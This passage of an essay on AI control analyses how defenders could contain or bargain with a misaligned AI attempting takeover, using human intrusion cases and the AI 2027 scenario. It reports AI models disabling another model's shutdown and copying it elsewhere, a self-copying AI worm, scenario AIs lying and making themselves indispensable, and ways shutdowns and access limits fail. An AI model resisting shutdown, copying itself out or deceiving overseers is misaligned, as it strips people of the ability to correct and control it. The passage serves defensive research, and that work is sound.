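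Defenders often miss a foothold, which only gives an intruder a way back in, but if they miss a copy of an AI, the whole intruder remains. Clark describes research on an AI worm that keeps copying itself across a network, so that the group survives when individual copies fail. Different models might also help each other. Fortune (2026) reports a study in which seven models were asked to do a task that would cause another model's shutdown, and acted to preserve that model. Their behaviour included disabling the shutdown and copying the other model elsewhere. Copies are reassuring in one respect, because an AI with safe copies elsewhere loses less when defenders find one and so, like thieves with spare footholds, has less reason to strike early.

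Muneeb Akhter did his damage within an hour, thinking at human speed. The 300,000 copies of Agent-4 each think about 50 times as fast as a human, so each could do two days' thinking in the hour that a committee might spend discussing a shutdown. Defenders who could wait a day to act against a human spy couldn't wait that long against Agent-4. But thinking faster doesn't make a virus grow or a shipment arrive any sooner, so an AI that needs such things gives defenders time to notice.

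An AI may be less likely than a human intruder to destroy things for the sake of it. Some human intruders, such as the one at Code Spaces, probably destroyed data out of spite. Nothing in the incidents of 2026 suggests that the models wanted revenge. An AI that cared only about its goal would have no reason to destroy anything once it was certain to lose. But it would also have no reason to spare people if harming them improved its chances even slightly, whereas a human criminal may have scruples. AI systems also learn from human writing, so it is possible that one would imitate human spite.

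Good backups could reverse much of the damage in the network cases, but they couldn't reverse deaths in an epidemic. The victim of an intrusion can also get outside help, as one of Scattered Spider's victims did from Microsoft. If an AI attacked many countries at once, there might be few unaffected organisations left to help. We can therefore learn something from the network cases about when a cornered AI might act, but very little about how bad a failed attempt could be.

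### Limiting what the AI can reach

The attackers who tried to spread ransomware through Sophos's firewalls failed because they had lost every means of doing so. Developers could try to put a powerful AI in the same position in advance by denying it access to weapons, biological laboratories, the systems that train its successor and the company's own security. In *AI 2027*, the company has put Agent-4 in charge of security because it is so good at hacking, so the AI under most suspicion controls the company's defences.

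Such limits cost money and slow a company down, so one with a rival two months behind will be tempted to relax them. Governments may be tempted too. In the follow-up scenario, several put Agent-4 in control of drones and missiles because they fear being left behind. An AI can also get around limits by persuading or paying people to act for it, as Agent-4 does with the terrorist groups.

### Preparing to recover

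To recover from a failed attempt, hospitals, banks and power companies would need not only copies of their data but also some way to work without the AI, perhaps with an older model that people trust more. In *AI 2027*, the company shuts down Agent-4, restarts the older Agent-3 and carries on more slowly. Officials in the scenario have also agreed to build an emergency shutdown system for data centres. In the scenario's follow-up, the tools for enforcing the settlement work only because people had invested in them beforehand.

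Kokotajlo's group has since gone further in the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway AI development and spend a decade working cautiously to make AI safe. Rodriguez and Cox report that the whole process is meant to stay reversible.

The more useful AI becomes, the more disruptive it is to switch off. When governments in the follow-up scenario shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, the economy falls into disarray and some people want to abandon the agreement. An AI could exploit this by making itself indispensable before anyone had reason to suspect it. Preparing vaccines and protective equipment could prevent some deaths, but those that occur can't be reversed.

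### Acting everywhere at once

Incident responders try to remove all of a spy's footholds at once, without warning. The equivalent for an AI would be to stop every copy, block its communications and cancel its passwords at the same moment. Even a partial version can help. In *AI 2027*, the committee locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so half a million copies can't easily coordinate. Researchers then question isolated copies separately and catch them telling contradictory lies.

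Secrecy would be hard to maintain. Scattered Spider had to break into its victims' messages to learn what responders were planning, but a company might have already given its AI access to those messages as part of its job. In the follow-up, the government spends a week openly testing Agent-4 before ordering its shutdown, which gives the AI warning. A secret plan would need people and computers that the AI had never been able to watch.

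A coordinated shutdown also works only on copies that people know about and can reach. The governments hosting Agent-4 in the follow-up refuse to let anyone inspect their data centres. titotal adds that the first failed attack could provoke others, because the remaining AIs would expect a crackdown. To guard against these early strikes, developers would have to be ready to restrict other suspect models when they stopped the first, including some that were probably harmless.

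### Leaving the AI a better option than attack

An AI that is too weak to win may have options besides attacking and giving up. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that people rarely share exactly the same values, yet don't usually try to seize power by force. In a reply, someone asks whether this would still hold if some AIs could take over very easily. An AI that has to act early can't take over easily, so it might accept one of those other options.

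Redwood Research proposes paying misaligned AIs to cooperate. A company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. In return, the AI would demonstrate that it was misaligned, stop sabotaging research and reveal any security weaknesses it knew of. The foundation would keep most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its word. The proposal is mainly for AIs with less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. A stronger AI with large ambitions would probably ignore the offer and try to take over.

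A deal could warn people by leading an AI to reveal what a failed takeover attempt would have revealed, without anyone getting hurt. There is also a little evidence that AI systems use an exit if they have one, as Anthropic's research model did once it could end its impossible task.

Alexa Pan's April 2026 reply, *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, is fairly optimistic but lists several obstacles. A company has no authority to promise an AI a share of humanity's future. If AI progress is very fast, there may be little time between when developers can control an AI without paying it and when it is so strong that it would refuse a deal. The AI may also fear that people will take its money back, since it has no legal right to own anything.

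The AI may not believe the offer is real. Researchers routinely place models in invented situations to see whether they misbehave, and can train them to believe false things. An AI that knows this may suspect that an offer of payment is another test, and that it will be retrained if it confesses. The fake opportunities that help people catch misaligned AIs therefore also make it harder to bargain with those AIs. Redwood Research suggests that companies adopt a marker that only they can produce, and never lie in messages that carry it.

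Pan favours payments that the AI can check immediately and nobody can take back. Developers could also tell every model to negotiate as if it were misaligned, so that negotiating would not amount to a confession. Another of Pan's ideas is a sanctuary where escaped AIs could retreat if they would rather live on an allowance than attack.

A payment that an AI can spend freely may also help it take over later, for example by letting it rent more computers. Paying an AI in response to threats would be worse, since other AIs would learn to make them. The offer would be safer if it were made early, before the AI has anything to threaten people with, and if the payment were for evidence and useful work. An AI that refused would be no worse off, so a standing offer would not by itself push it into attacking.
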